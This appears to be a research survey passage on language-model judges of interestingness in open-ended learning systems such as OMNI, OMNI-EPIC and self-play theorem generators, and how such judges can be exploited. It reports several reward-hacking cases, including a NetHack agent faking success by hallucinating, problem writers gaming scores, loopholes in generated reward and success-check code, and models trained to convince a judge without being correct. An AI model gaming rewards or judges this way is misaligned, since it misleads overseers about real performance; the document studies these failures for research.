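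The judge did worst on definitions. Mathlib's documentation also marks 2,735 main definitions, and the judge's AUROC for these was 0.549, close to chance. The features reached 0.609 and later use reached 0.677, although for theorems later use had added nothing to the features. Gangloff attributes this to people valuing theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. This seriously limits a program meant to invent new concepts, because it has to decide which definitions to keep before anyone has used them.

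In the test most like a search, Qwen2.5-32B wrote duller variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems: special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants. A prover confirmed that the variants were true. The judge then ranked each original against its variants, typically in a group of six. It put the original first in 34% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. The features did about as well as the judge (33%) after Gangloff removed those that used the preceding text in the file. The file's author had written that text to lead up to the original.

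This test assumes that the original is better than its variants because someone chose to keep it. Nobody asked mathematicians to compare them, and some of the generalisations may have been just as interesting. The variants were also meant to be dull, whereas a search would produce variants that the judge rates highly, which should be harder to tell from good theorems.

### Ratings of contest problems

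For *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college-level experience of mathematics through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The problems came from a set of 18: eight from American school contests, an altered version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?". Twelve models, including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek R1, rated the same problems, normally 20 times each.

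Mishra and colleagues averaged the ratings for each problem and computed R², the share of the variation in the human averages that a model's averages account for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 and was highest for the three Mistral models. When the researchers split the people randomly into two groups, the R² between the groups' averages was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted average opinion about as well as another group of people would. But 18 problems is a small sample, and including an obviously dull item like 28 + 13 makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

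The models' ratings of interest tracked their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The R² between a rater's interest and difficulty ratings was 0.47 for the average participant and about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, including 0.96 for o3. This correlation does little harm on ordinary contest problems, because harder problems often are more interesting. But a search could exploit it by adding steps and conditions that make a problem harder but no more interesting.

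### The missing spread of opinion

People also disagree about what is interesting, and most of the models failed to reproduce this. Mishra and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of ratings with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. Ratings from two random groups of people were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B's ratings were the closest to people's, at 12.4 points, while GPT-5's were at 21.2 and o3's at 21.9.

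In a survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how important various qualities, such as an elegant solution, are in making a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, but most models chose only one or two levels of importance for each quality, even across 50 attempts.

Averages hide this kind of disagreement. If half the readers rate a problem 90 and the other half rate it 10, its average is 50, the same as a problem everyone rates 50. A search guided by average ratings would treat the two alike, though only the first strongly interests some readers. A judge whose ratings reflect a single fixed taste could also narrow a search to a few forms it rates highly, even if it overrates none of them.

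Pooling several models brought their ratings closer to people's. The combined ratings of three Mistral models and o3 were 9.1 points from the human ratings, as close as one group of people was to another, and this held on problems the researchers had not used to choose the pool. The mix of models matters, since GPT-5 and o3 together were still 20.6 points away. But a small distance does not show that models rate problems high or low for reasons similar to people's, because random noise would also spread out a model's ratings.

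The researchers also tested the models on problems that models had written. Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 each wrote 30 problems, with instructions to make them interesting. The researchers removed 12 invalid problems, and 30 people then rated 24 of the rest without knowing that models had written them. People liked the problems reasonably well, and the average rating for each model's problems was between 59 and 63.

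But the models could no longer predict which of the problems people would prefer. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.336 (an R² of about 0.11), and with so few problems that could have been chance. The models that had agreed best with people on the human-written problems did not do better here. Part of the drop may be because all the new problems were attempts at something interesting, with no problem like 28 + 13 to make the ranking easy. A search faces the same difficulty, because its candidates are also meant to be interesting.

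### Average agreement and selection

AUROC counts every part of the ranking equally, but a search depends mostly on the top. Suppose a flaw in the judge gave the highest possible score to one in 1,000 of Mathlib's unmarked theorems, or about 234 of them. The judge's AUROC for marked theorems would fall by less than 0.001, too little to notice. But a search that kept the 100 highest-scoring theorems would keep only these wrongly scored ones, as in the best-of-n example with a loophole.

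Average agreement is still worth measuring. Gui and colleagues, studying reward models, tried to predict where limiting the number of candidates would improve results. A statistic based only on the top scores predicted this with an AUROC of 0.983, but ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. A judge that misjudges the top-scoring answers often makes mistakes elsewhere too. However, each choice was between at most 32 answers, and no one had optimised the answers to raise the judge's scores.

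A judge's accuracy on fixed items is a weaker guide to its usefulness once a model trains against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the system trained on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n selection but is necessary but not sufficient for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a judge with a perfect ranking of outputs is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse in training than a less accurate one. A perfect ranking has no mistakes to exploit, so a judge's usefulness in training must depend on more than its accuracy.

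One mathematical system has put a judge model under sustained pressure. In Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, one model writes Lean problems to help a second model, the solver, work up to theorems it cannot yet prove. A third model, the Guide, scores each new problem by this formula:

Guide score = relevance (0 to 5) + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Complexity runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. Any problem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero. The problem writer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for problems that the solver proves only occasionally.

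Without the Guide, the writer exploited the remaining score. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. The solver had more problems to practise on but proved fewer of the target theorems. With the Guide, the problems stayed close to the originals in length and form throughout a run of about 200 rounds. The estimated long-run share of theorems proved was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small gap given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points.

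This shows that a judge model can hold up under training, but the researchers had closed some loopholes by hand before the main run. They wrote the Guide's instructions during a long trial run, in which they read the generated problems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to penalize them. People did not rate the problems from the main run. The researchers tracked length and the use of "or", which the instructions already discouraged, so they could have missed a different kind of exploit unless it also slowed the solver down.

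### An experiment that would test the judge

A better test would measure human opinion as the pressure rises. A generator could write K theorems on each of several topics, with Lean checking the proofs. The judge would score every theorem, and mathematicians who did not know the scores would rate every theorem for interest. Let r(j) be the human rating of the theorem that the judge ranks jth from the bottom. If a search draws N of the K theorems at random and keeps the judge's favourite, the expected human rating of its choice is:

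V(N) = Σ r(j) · C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that theorem j is the highest-ranked of the N. One set of ratings is enough to calculate V(N) for every N up to K. Gui and colleagues used this method on answers that a program or an answer key could check. With 64 theorems on each of 20 topics and three raters per theorem, the experiment would need 3,840 ratings, roughly ten times as many as Mishra and colleagues collected for model-written problems. If V(N) levelled off or fell as N grew, the judge would be giving higher scores to theorems that people liked no better.

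A fixed pool cannot show what happens when the generator adapts to the judge. To test this, the researchers would train or evolve the generator against the judge's score and take samples after, say, 1, 10 and 100 rounds. A control generator would run for the same number of rounds with random selection. Mathematicians would then rate samples from both, mixed with theorems by people, without knowing the source of each.

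If the judge's scores rose and the human ratings did not, the researchers would still have to find which property of the theorems had raised the scores. They could look for something that had become more common under selection, such as extra hypotheses or the vocabulary of famous theorems, and add it to ordinary theorems. If this raised the judge's scores but not the human ratings, they would have found the property the search was exploiting. A second model could not safely replace the mathematicians, because Gangloff's two judges, from different companies, ranked theorems almost alike (a rank correlation of 0.895) and might well share a weakness.

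## OMNI: a language model filters the tasks an agent trains on

Bailey and colleagues trained one model to write problems that another model would score well. OMNI, the system that introduced models of interestingness, created much less pressure to game its judge. Zhang and colleagues built it in 2023 to choose practice tasks for a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The agent earns reward for completing tasks, whether or not the judge calls them interesting, so its training doesn't reward it for influencing the judge.

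### How OMNI picks a task

Learning progress is the speed at which an agent's performance on a task is changing. OMNI estimates it from two moving averages of the agent's success rate on that task. After each new measurement s, the program updates an average m:

m ← (1 − a) · m + a · s

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results lose weight. Two averages are kept, and the one with the larger a reacts faster. Learning progress is the absolute difference between them.

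Suppose the success rate rises by r at every update. Both averages lag behind it, and the gap between them settles at r · (1/a_slow − 1/a_fast). If a_slow is 0.01 and a_fast is 0.1, for example, the gap is 90r. An agent that improves twice as fast therefore shows twice the learning progress. When the success rate stops changing, the slow average catches up and the gap closes, whether the agent has mastered the task or keeps failing at it. Learning progress is the absolute value of the gap, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

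The program then prompts GPT-3 or GPT-4, depending on the experiment, to label each task as interesting or boring given what the agent can already do. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, keeps the weights of the interesting ones unchanged, and picks the next task at random with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose the agent can already collect one piece of wood, and three tasks remain:

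| Task | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress | Verdict | Chance without judge | Chance with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect two pieces of wood | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Boring | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Place a table | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Interesting | 33.3% | 99.8% |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | Interesting | 0% | 0% |

The published algorithm also rescales learning progress before sampling, so its percentages would differ, but the judge has the same effect. Without the judge, the agent spends most of its time collecting a second piece of wood, because it is improving fastest at that task.

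Multiplying the two signals keeps the agent from wasting time on an impossible task that the judge wrongly approves, such as the diamond here, because learning progress on that task stays at zero. It doesn't help when the judge approves a worthless task that is easy to learn.

A boring verdict also has less effect than it seems to, because the weights are relative. If 90 boring tasks each had a learning progress of 0.20 and the table were the only interesting task, the boring tasks would together get about 15% of the practice, and all of it once the agent had mastered the table.

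### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often. The main experiment used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. They ran each method ten times. Other experiments used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows short written instructions, and AI2-THOR, which simulates the rooms of a house. In the AI2-THOR experiment, set in a kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself.

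| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Uniform sampling predictably did poorly in Crafter because about 91% of its practice went to impossible tasks. Learning progress avoids this problem without a judge. The judge accounts for the rise from 55 tasks to 82.

Crafter had only 15 interesting tasks, so at least 67 of the 82 that OMNI's agents learned were tasks the experimenters had labelled boring. This is probably because skills carry over. An agent that has learned to mine stone, for example, can mine several pieces with little extra practice. If so, the filter helped agents learn boring tasks by having them practise interesting ones instead, which is a good reason to use it in training. But the count measures how many tasks an agent can do, not whether people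 would find the chosen tasks interesting.

### Boring mostly meant repetitive

The experimenters defined boring tasks mainly as repetitive ones, such as collecting more of something the agent can already collect. A short program could catch many of these by deleting the number from each task's name and looking for duplicates. Recognising them therefore takes little of the broad human taste that the language model was meant to supply.

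Zhang and colleagues made the repetition harder to spot by testing compound tasks, which join existing tasks, and synonymous tasks, which reword an existing task. Deleting numbers would not catch either kind, so a judge needs some understanding of language to recognise them. But a model could sort these disguised repeats correctly without being able to tell a promising new task from a pointless one.

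OMNI also compares the language model with an oracle, a judge that already has the correct labels. The comparison measures how much the model's labelling mistakes hurt training. But the labels came from the experimenters, so even a perfect match would show only that the model had recovered their rule. Detecting an exploit would require people's ratings of the tasks that the judge favoured, and nobody collected those.

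An exploit had little chance to appear anyway. In Crafter and BabyAI, the judge only filtered a list of tasks that the experimenters had fixed in advance. In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 could propose any task, but the researchers did not train it on the verdicts, so it could not learn which proposals scored well.

Later systems kept the filter and used it to decide which tasks enter a growing archive. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes one that generates families of tasks for testing language models. It uses embeddings to find the three most similar families in the archive, then adds the new family only if a model judges it "interestingly new" compared with those three. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), OMNI's direct successor, makes a similar comparison and also generates the code for each environment. Looking up neighbours keeps the prompt short, but it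 can let repeats through. If a reworded repeat has an embedding far from the original's, the prompt leaves out the original and the judge has no basis for rejecting the copy.

### The authors' own warning

Zhang and colleagues warned that any model of interestingness will show pathologies once something optimises against it. Their example was a task generator fine-tuned (trained further, changing its parameters) to produce tasks that the model judges interesting. Such a generator could learn which wording or subject gets a task judged interesting and put it in every task.

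The closest published experiment to this example is by Bailey and colleagues, although their Guide scored the writer's problems for relevance and clarity instead of interestingness. The average Guide score started high and stayed there, while the other part of the reward, for problems that were hard but solvable, rose. So the writer mostly learned to make its problems more useful for practice without lowering its Guide score. It had less to gain from finding a flaw in the Guide than a writer that started with low scores would have.

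Two of their comparisons concern simpler ways to avoid the danger. In one, the writer had no target theorem and no Guide. A fixed prompt asked it for theorems that were "interesting and mathematically meaningful", and it was rewarded for difficulty. It produced many hard problems, but the solver did no better on the target theorems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Asking a generator for interesting work evidently achieves little if it is rewarded for something else.

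In the other comparison, the researchers did not train the writer, just as OMNI did not train GPT-4 in the kitchen. An untrained writer can't learn to exploit anything, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and ran short of practice. The solver ended up solving fewer target theorems than it did with a writer trained without the Guide, so in this experiment, leaving the writer untrained hurt the solver's performance more than the exploitation did.

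Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, also trained a question writer on a judge's scores. One small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, played the writer, the solver and the judge, and training updated all three roles together. The writer's reward was:

reward = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

The judge scores a question's quality, meaning whether it is clear and solvable. Difficulty is 1 minus the average score the judge gives to the solver's answers. Format measures only whether a program can read the question. The system discards any question with quality below 0.7 before the solver trains on it.

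Adding the scores gives weaker protection than multiplying them. With a format score of 1, the writer's reward is 0.73 for a badly flawed question (quality 0.3) that the solver can't answer (difficulty 0.9). With the same format score, the reward is 0.70 for a good question (quality 0.9) that the solver usually gets right (difficulty 0.2). The filter keeps the flawed question away from the solver, but the published algorithm still rewards the writer for it. Bailey and colleagues' formula gives no reward for a problem that the solver never solves.

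The judge in this system changes during training, but its reward depends only on whether its output has the right format, so nothing in that reward makes its judgments of questions more accurate. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54% across several benchmarks. This suggests that the solver improved, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the later questions to the early ones.

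Researchers can also leave out the judge and reward the writer for its measured effect on the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) does this with gradients, which describe how training on a problem would change the solver's parameters. The writer gets a higher reward when the gradient from its problem points in the same direction as the gradient from a set of reference problems. The writer learned to do this simply by copying the seed problem on which its reward depended. Adding a novelty factor to the reward suppressed the copying. A formula closely tied to learning therefore had a loophole too, though a language model asked whether the copy was new would probably have caught it.

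### An agent that dreamed of its goal

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent directly on a language model's preferences. The agent played NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play. The researchers trained a small network to predict these choices and used its output as the agent's reward. They also divided the reward for each message by a power of the number of times that message had already appeared in the game, so the reward shrank each time an event was repeated.

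Agents trained only on this learned reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also survived longer and killed more monsters, which human players also try to do.

Klissarov and colleagues combined the learned reward with a reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The program recorded a success in about 30% of games, but the agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the Oracle, which the program counted as finding the Oracle.

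The loophole was in the program's test for success, not in the language model's preferences. But those preferences gave the agent the survival skills that the trick required, and agents trained only on the game's reward never found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when combined. When they changed the rules so that success while hallucinating did not count, the method still worked, but less often.

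OMNI also combines two signals, one of which, learning progress, depends on a test for success. If an agent fooled that test, its rising success rate would look like progress. The judge's input would then list the task as mastered, and the judge could recommend harder tasks that build on a skill the agent doesn't have.

Rewording the prompt to Llama 2, with almost no change in meaning, made the trick disappear. The agent trained with the new wording went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Whether an exploit appears can therefore depend on details that seem irrelevant, so one clean run with one prompt is weak evidence that the next run will also be clean.

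### Asking people again

Zhang and colleagues proposed open-endedness with human feedback as a remedy. People would judge the tasks the system was currently producing, the researchers would use those judgments to update the model of interestingness, and the cycle would repeat as the search continued.

Collecting ratings during the search is more efficient than collecting them all at the start, because selection makes tasks that exploit a loophole more common. If one task in 1,000 uses a loophole, 100 early ratings will probably miss it. Once half of the search's tasks use it, ten ratings will include at least one such task 99.9% of the time. Raters must still recognise that something is wrong, and the updated judge must learn the general fault instead of just rejecting a few examples. The feedback must also arrive before the archive fills with bad starting points.

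Nobody seems to have tested the whole proposal. The closest work is by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, three of whom also worked on OMNI. Their method learns which differences matter in a quality-diversity search. A person sees three artefacts and says which of two is more like the first. A small model places each artefact at a point z, and training reduces this loss:

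loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

D is distance, z₂ is the artefact the person found more similar to the first, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the less similar artefact is at least m farther from the first than z₂ is. As the search finds better artefacts, the method collects new comparisons from the archive and updates the model.

On a simulated robot arm, Ding and colleagues compared this with a version that learned from random early artefacts and never updated. They used a score from 0 to 100 that rewards the quality and variety of everything the search found. The updated measure scored 72.5 and the fixed one 54.5, while a search given the true measure of difference scored 74.8. In a maze, the scores were 42.0, 35.6 and 42.7, in the same order. The maze result is less clear, because the solutions left in the final archive scored no better with updating (22.5) than without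 it (23.7).

These results support one part of the proposal, which is that a measure learned from early artefacts can become outdated and new comparisons can repair it. But in both tasks, a program supplied the "human" answers by calculating the true distances, so they were always correct. Real people would be slower and would sometimes disagree.

In the third task, generating varied images from a text prompt, a model trained on human similarity judgments replaced the program, which brought the judgments closer to real human taste. Fifty people compared the results with those of a simpler method that generated the same number of images and kept the ones that best matched the prompt. For prompts about a single subject, participants preferred the new method's images 58.4% of the time and the simpler method's 31.9%. This comparison doesn't show how much the updating helped, because the simpler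 method had no learned measure of difference.

The updates also changed only the measure of variety. A separate vision-language model, CLIP, scored how well each image matched its prompt, and it was not updated. If the search had found a weakness in CLIP, the new comparisons would not have corrected it.

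## OMNI-EPIC: language models write the environments and judge them

The judge in OMNI mostly sorted tasks that the experimenters had written. In OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC*, language models propose each task, program the simulated world, and write both the reward that trains the robot and the test for success. A language model also judges whether each new task is interesting. Any of these steps can go wrong, but they face very different amounts of selection pressure. The interestingness judge evaluates each proposal once, while the robot is trained on the reward code for two million time steps.

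### How the system makes a task

The robot is a simulated R2D2 that can drive, turn and jump but cannot pick anything up. The archive starts with three written tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. To make a new task, the program picks one from the archive at random and uses embeddings to find the most similar ones, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. It gives these to Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, and prompts it for a task that is learnable and interesting.

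Early in one run, the model proposed a bridge with moving segments. Two platforms stand 20 metres apart, and five coloured segments between them rise and fall by up to a metre every two seconds, each slightly out of step with the next. The robot has to time its jumps to get across.

Claude 3 Opus then turned this description into a Python program for a physics simulator. The program places the objects, moves the segments, calculates the reward, ends the attempt if the robot falls, and tests for success. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. This description had a small mistake, because five 3-metre segments cannot fill the 17 metres between the platforms. The code made them 3.4 metres long.

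Next, GPT-4o compared the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and judged again whether it was interesting. Under the prompt, a task is interesting if it is novel; creative or surprising; fun to watch; hard enough to count as progress; or useful to people. Meeting one of these five criteria is enough, which makes the filter lenient. If the model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dull task met each criterion, it would accept 23% of dull tasks. The program discards rejected tasks and prompts the model for new ones.

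The robot then trained on the bridge. For each new task, training starts from the controller (the trained network that steers the robot) for the most similar task already learned. If the robot fails, a model revises the environment and the robot tries again, a limited number of times. The task then enters the archive as solved or failed.

The robot learned to cross the moving bridge, and the system later combined that task with the gapped bridge. The result, task 4, has six moving segments separated by 1-metre gaps. The robot continued training from its controller for the moving bridge and learned this task too.

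### What the runs produced

In the longest run, which had 200 iterations, the researchers skipped training to save time and assumed that the robot solved every task whose code ran. The proposals moved far from the three starting tasks, to dodgeball, conveyor belts and waiting tables in a busy restaurant.

Many of these tasks were impossible for the robot. Although the prompt ruled out tasks that involve picking up or carrying objects, one proposal has the robot sort debris on a building site, and another has it fetch a ball that is too heavy to push all the way. Real training would have marked such tasks as failures and steered later proposals away from them. The run therefore shows how varied the proposals are but not whether a robot could learn from them.

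To measure variety, the researchers computed an embedding of each task's description and code, reduced it to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a 50 by 50 grid contained at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either a version without an archive or a version without a model of interestingness.

The paper reports p < 0.05 for this result, using a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the runs by rank. But each version had only three runs, and with three against three, the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every OMNI-EPIC run ranks above every run it is compared with. The same embedding model also chose which old tasks the judge saw. A judge that rejects tasks resembling their neighbours in this embedding will tend to spread the archive across it, whether or not people would find the tasks more varied.

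The researchers also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe most fully, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 as uninteresting. They then changed one part of the system at a time, apparently with one run for each change:

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Example tasks drawn at random, not by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
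| Prompt asks for interesting tasks but not learnable ones | 0 |

The last row suggests that favoring interesting tasks does little for training unless something also keeps the tasks from being too hard for the agent to learn. The comparison is confounded, though, because that prompt also specified rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder.

Reusing controllers also helped. Over five repetitions with 25 tasks each, the robot learned a median of 63.2% of tasks when it built on earlier controllers and 36.8% when it started each task from scratch.

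### A judge that also measures progress

ANNECS, an older measure of progress in open-ended systems, counts the environments that a system has created and solved, excluding those that were too easy or too hard when they first appeared. It does not measure whether they are interesting, so OMNI-EPIC introduced ANNECS-OMNI, which counts an environment only if a foundation model also judges it interesting compared with the tasks already solved.

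OMNI-EPIC scored higher than both controls on ANNECS-OMNI, and its score kept rising throughout the runs. The paper calls this evidence that the system keeps creating meaningfully new and interesting tasks. But OMNI-EPIC's scores on ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical, so the interestingness criterion that ANNECS-OMNI adds removed none of its tasks.

This is to be expected when similar judges select the tasks and measure the results. Every task that reached training had already passed a model's test of interestingness, and ANNECS-OMNI relies on a model's answer to nearly the same question. If people found only half of those tasks interesting, ANNECS-OMNI could still count all of them. The comparison also favours OMNI-EPIC over the control without a judge, whose tasks had not gone through any such test. OMNI-EPIC did beat both controls on plain ANNECS, so its lead does not depend entirely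 on the model's opinion of its tasks. A later study of evolved images has the same overlap between selection and measurement.

The study's 50 human participants judged only whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting. Human ratings of how interesting the tasks were would have settled the question.

Even so, the search had little opportunity to exploit the judge. As in OMNI's kitchen experiment, the researchers did not train the task generator, and its prompt left out rejected tasks. The judge also rejected few tasks, passing 22 out of 23 in the run above. If a trick guaranteed acceptance, new tasks always copied it from the examples in the prompt, and other tasks passed at that rate, the odds of a task using the trick would take about 16 rounds to double. A longer run with a stricter judge would give such tricks more chance to spread.

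Such a run might exploit the gap between a task's description and its code. The description of the building site includes a bulldozer that pushes piles of dirt and an excavator that swings its arm. The code contains no dirt, and it represents the bulldozer as a box and the excavator as a sphere moving in a circle. The judge receives both the description and the code, but nobody has tested which affects its verdict more. If the description does, a search could get simple worlds approved by describing them elaborately.

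The researchers also mention that the generator could alternate between a few types of task that the judge always rejects because they resemble old ones. They consider this failure unlikely, and it would waste time without putting bad tasks in the archive.

### Loopholes in the reward code

Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on the reward than the search puts on the judge. In task 4, the bridge with gaps and moving segments, the reward at each time step is:

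reward = h + (d_before − d_after) / Δt

Here h is 1 if the robot is higher than the platform's surface and −1 otherwise, d is the horizontal distance to the centre of the far platform, and Δt is the length of a time step. The second term rewards progress. Over a whole attempt it adds up to the net distance covered divided by Δt, so the robot gains nothing by driving back and forth. A metre of progress adds as much reward as a second of standing safely on the platform.

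The attempt continues after the robot arrives, so a robot that crosses safely keeps collecting the reward for staying up and always earns more than one that waits at the start. But the code for task 17, in which the robot presses a button to lower a drawbridge, ends the attempt on arrival. The progress reward for crossing is about equal to the reward for standing still for 24 seconds, so in a long enough attempt a robot could earn more by never finishing. Training gives less weight to later rewards, which reduces the benefit of waiting.

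Task 25 has a more obvious loophole. The robot is supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The code gives 10 points each time the robot goes from not touching the wall to touching it, so the robot could collect points by driving round the box and bumping into the wall repeatedly.

These loopholes are visible in the published code, but *OMNI-EPIC* does not report a robot exploiting them. A later system by a team that includes two of the same researchers had a similar problem. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used a language model to write practice levels for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The game rewards simple actions such as eating and gathering resources. Without a bonus for reaching a level's goal, the agent collected these rewards and ignored the goal.

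This misled the level generator as well as the agent. The generator received the agent's success rates, in which a level the agent ignored looked the same as one that was too hard. The team therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice what the agent had recently earned per attempt at the full game.

Their system, DiCode, has no judge of interestingness. It chooses which levels to build on by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Agents trained with DiCode averaged 48.55 in the full game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. But Mitsides and colleagues point out that the formula can overrate levels decided by chance. A level that amounts to a coin toss keeps the maximum score however long the agent trains, while one that the agent wins 90% of the time scores 0.09. They suggest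 adding a measure of learning progress, which would be zero for the coin toss. DiCode can do without a judge of interestingness partly because it has a fixed goal, mastering Craftax, which an open-ended search would lack.

### The test for success

*OMNI-EPIC* argues that the success check is less open to reward hacking than the reward because the agent does not learn from the check. The agent therefore cannot discover the check's flaws directly through training. But the same model writes both functions in the same program, so both can contain the same mistake.

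This happened in task 19, where the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. The success check mistakenly measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's. The reward function makes the same error and gives the robot 5 extra points for every time step it spends in the zone. Training therefore rewards the robot for driving there without the cube, and the check would count that as success. The code for the nearly identical task 18 correctly measures the cube's distance. Similarly, in task 25, any contact with the wall earns the reward and passes the check. The paper reports no false success on task 19 or task 25.

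Other checks are too strict. In task 4, the goal as described is to reach the far platform, which is 3 metres wide, but the code requires the robot to get within 25 centimetres of the centre. The code apparently uses the platform's thickness instead of its width, though the robot still passed.

A wrong pass does more harm than a wrong failure. As in OMNI, it can lead to harder tasks that build on a skill the agent lacks, and here the robot's controller may also become the starting point for other tasks. Wrong passes also make up a larger share of successes as the tasks get harder. Suppose that 5% of checks pass whatever the robot does. If the robot learns 60% of the other tasks, about 8% of the recorded successes are false, but if it learns only 10%, about 34% are. In OMNI-EPIC's runs, the share of tasks learned fell over time. Revising a failed task adds to the risk, since each revision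 may introduce a check that passes too easily.

The human study is only weak evidence that the check is reliable. Participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and decided whether it had succeeded. They agreed with the check 72.7% of the time, but this figure does not show how many of the disagreements were wrong passes and how many were wrong failures. In the run with 16 solved and 6 failed tasks, someone who answered "yes" to every video would have agreed with the check just as often.

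The researchers considered using a vision-language model as the success detector, giving it the task description, the code and snapshots of the robot taken every second. Such a detector might detect that the cube in task 19 had not moved, and it could assess tasks that are hard to check with code, such as building a castle. The researchers rejected the idea because the models were too inaccurate in preliminary tests, though they give no error rates. Those models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

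When a model checks for success, a system trained on its verdicts can also learn to convince the checker without succeeding. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school mathematics problems, using a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and 55% of them passed even when three judges from different families all had to agree. The models' reasoning was suppressed, which may have made the problem worse. OMNI-EPIC avoids this kind of pressure because it does not train its robot on the success check.

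### Later task generators

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) applied a similar loop to testing language models. One model, the "scientist", writes families of test questions for another model and keeps those it judges interesting. Across 5,000 attempts at testing GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself kept 1,330 families as the scientist, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept 2,873.

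Claude may have been more inventive, or it may have judged proposals more leniently. The counts can't distinguish the two, because each scientist judged its own proposals. GPT-4o was still accepting about 20% of its new proposals at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that it had more abilities to discover, but a lenient filter would also keep accepting proposals.

Their human survey, like the one for OMNI-EPIC, did not cover interestingness. People considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring of the answers. The scoring was slightly too generous, and people agreed with it less on very difficult tasks, which an open-ended search is likely to move towards.

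Other generators add filters for faults that a judge of novelty might miss. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* evolves language models alongside the tasks that test them. A judge model reads sample answers from each new model and removes models that write gibberish. The system also removes any task that no model can solve. This filters out tasks whose scoring is broken or too strict, but it cannot catch scoring that is too lenient, and it discards valid tasks that are too hard for the current models.

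Unsolvable tasks become a serious problem once a generator trains on a reward for difficulty. According to *Skill Self-Play* (2026), such generators often learn to write ill-posed or impossible tasks. The paper adds a filter that gives the generator no reward for a badly formed task. These generators exploit a difficulty score rather than a model's taste, but continued training would also push them to get past a filter of this kind.

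*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) deals with that pressure by updating the judge. Running the solver on every new task takes a lot of compute, so a small learned model, called a probe, predicts how useful each task will be for training, and the generator trains on those predictions. When the probe rates a task highly but the solver fails it, the task becomes a negative example for the next version of the probe. This works because the solver's results provide an outside check, which a judge of interestingness would need people to provide.

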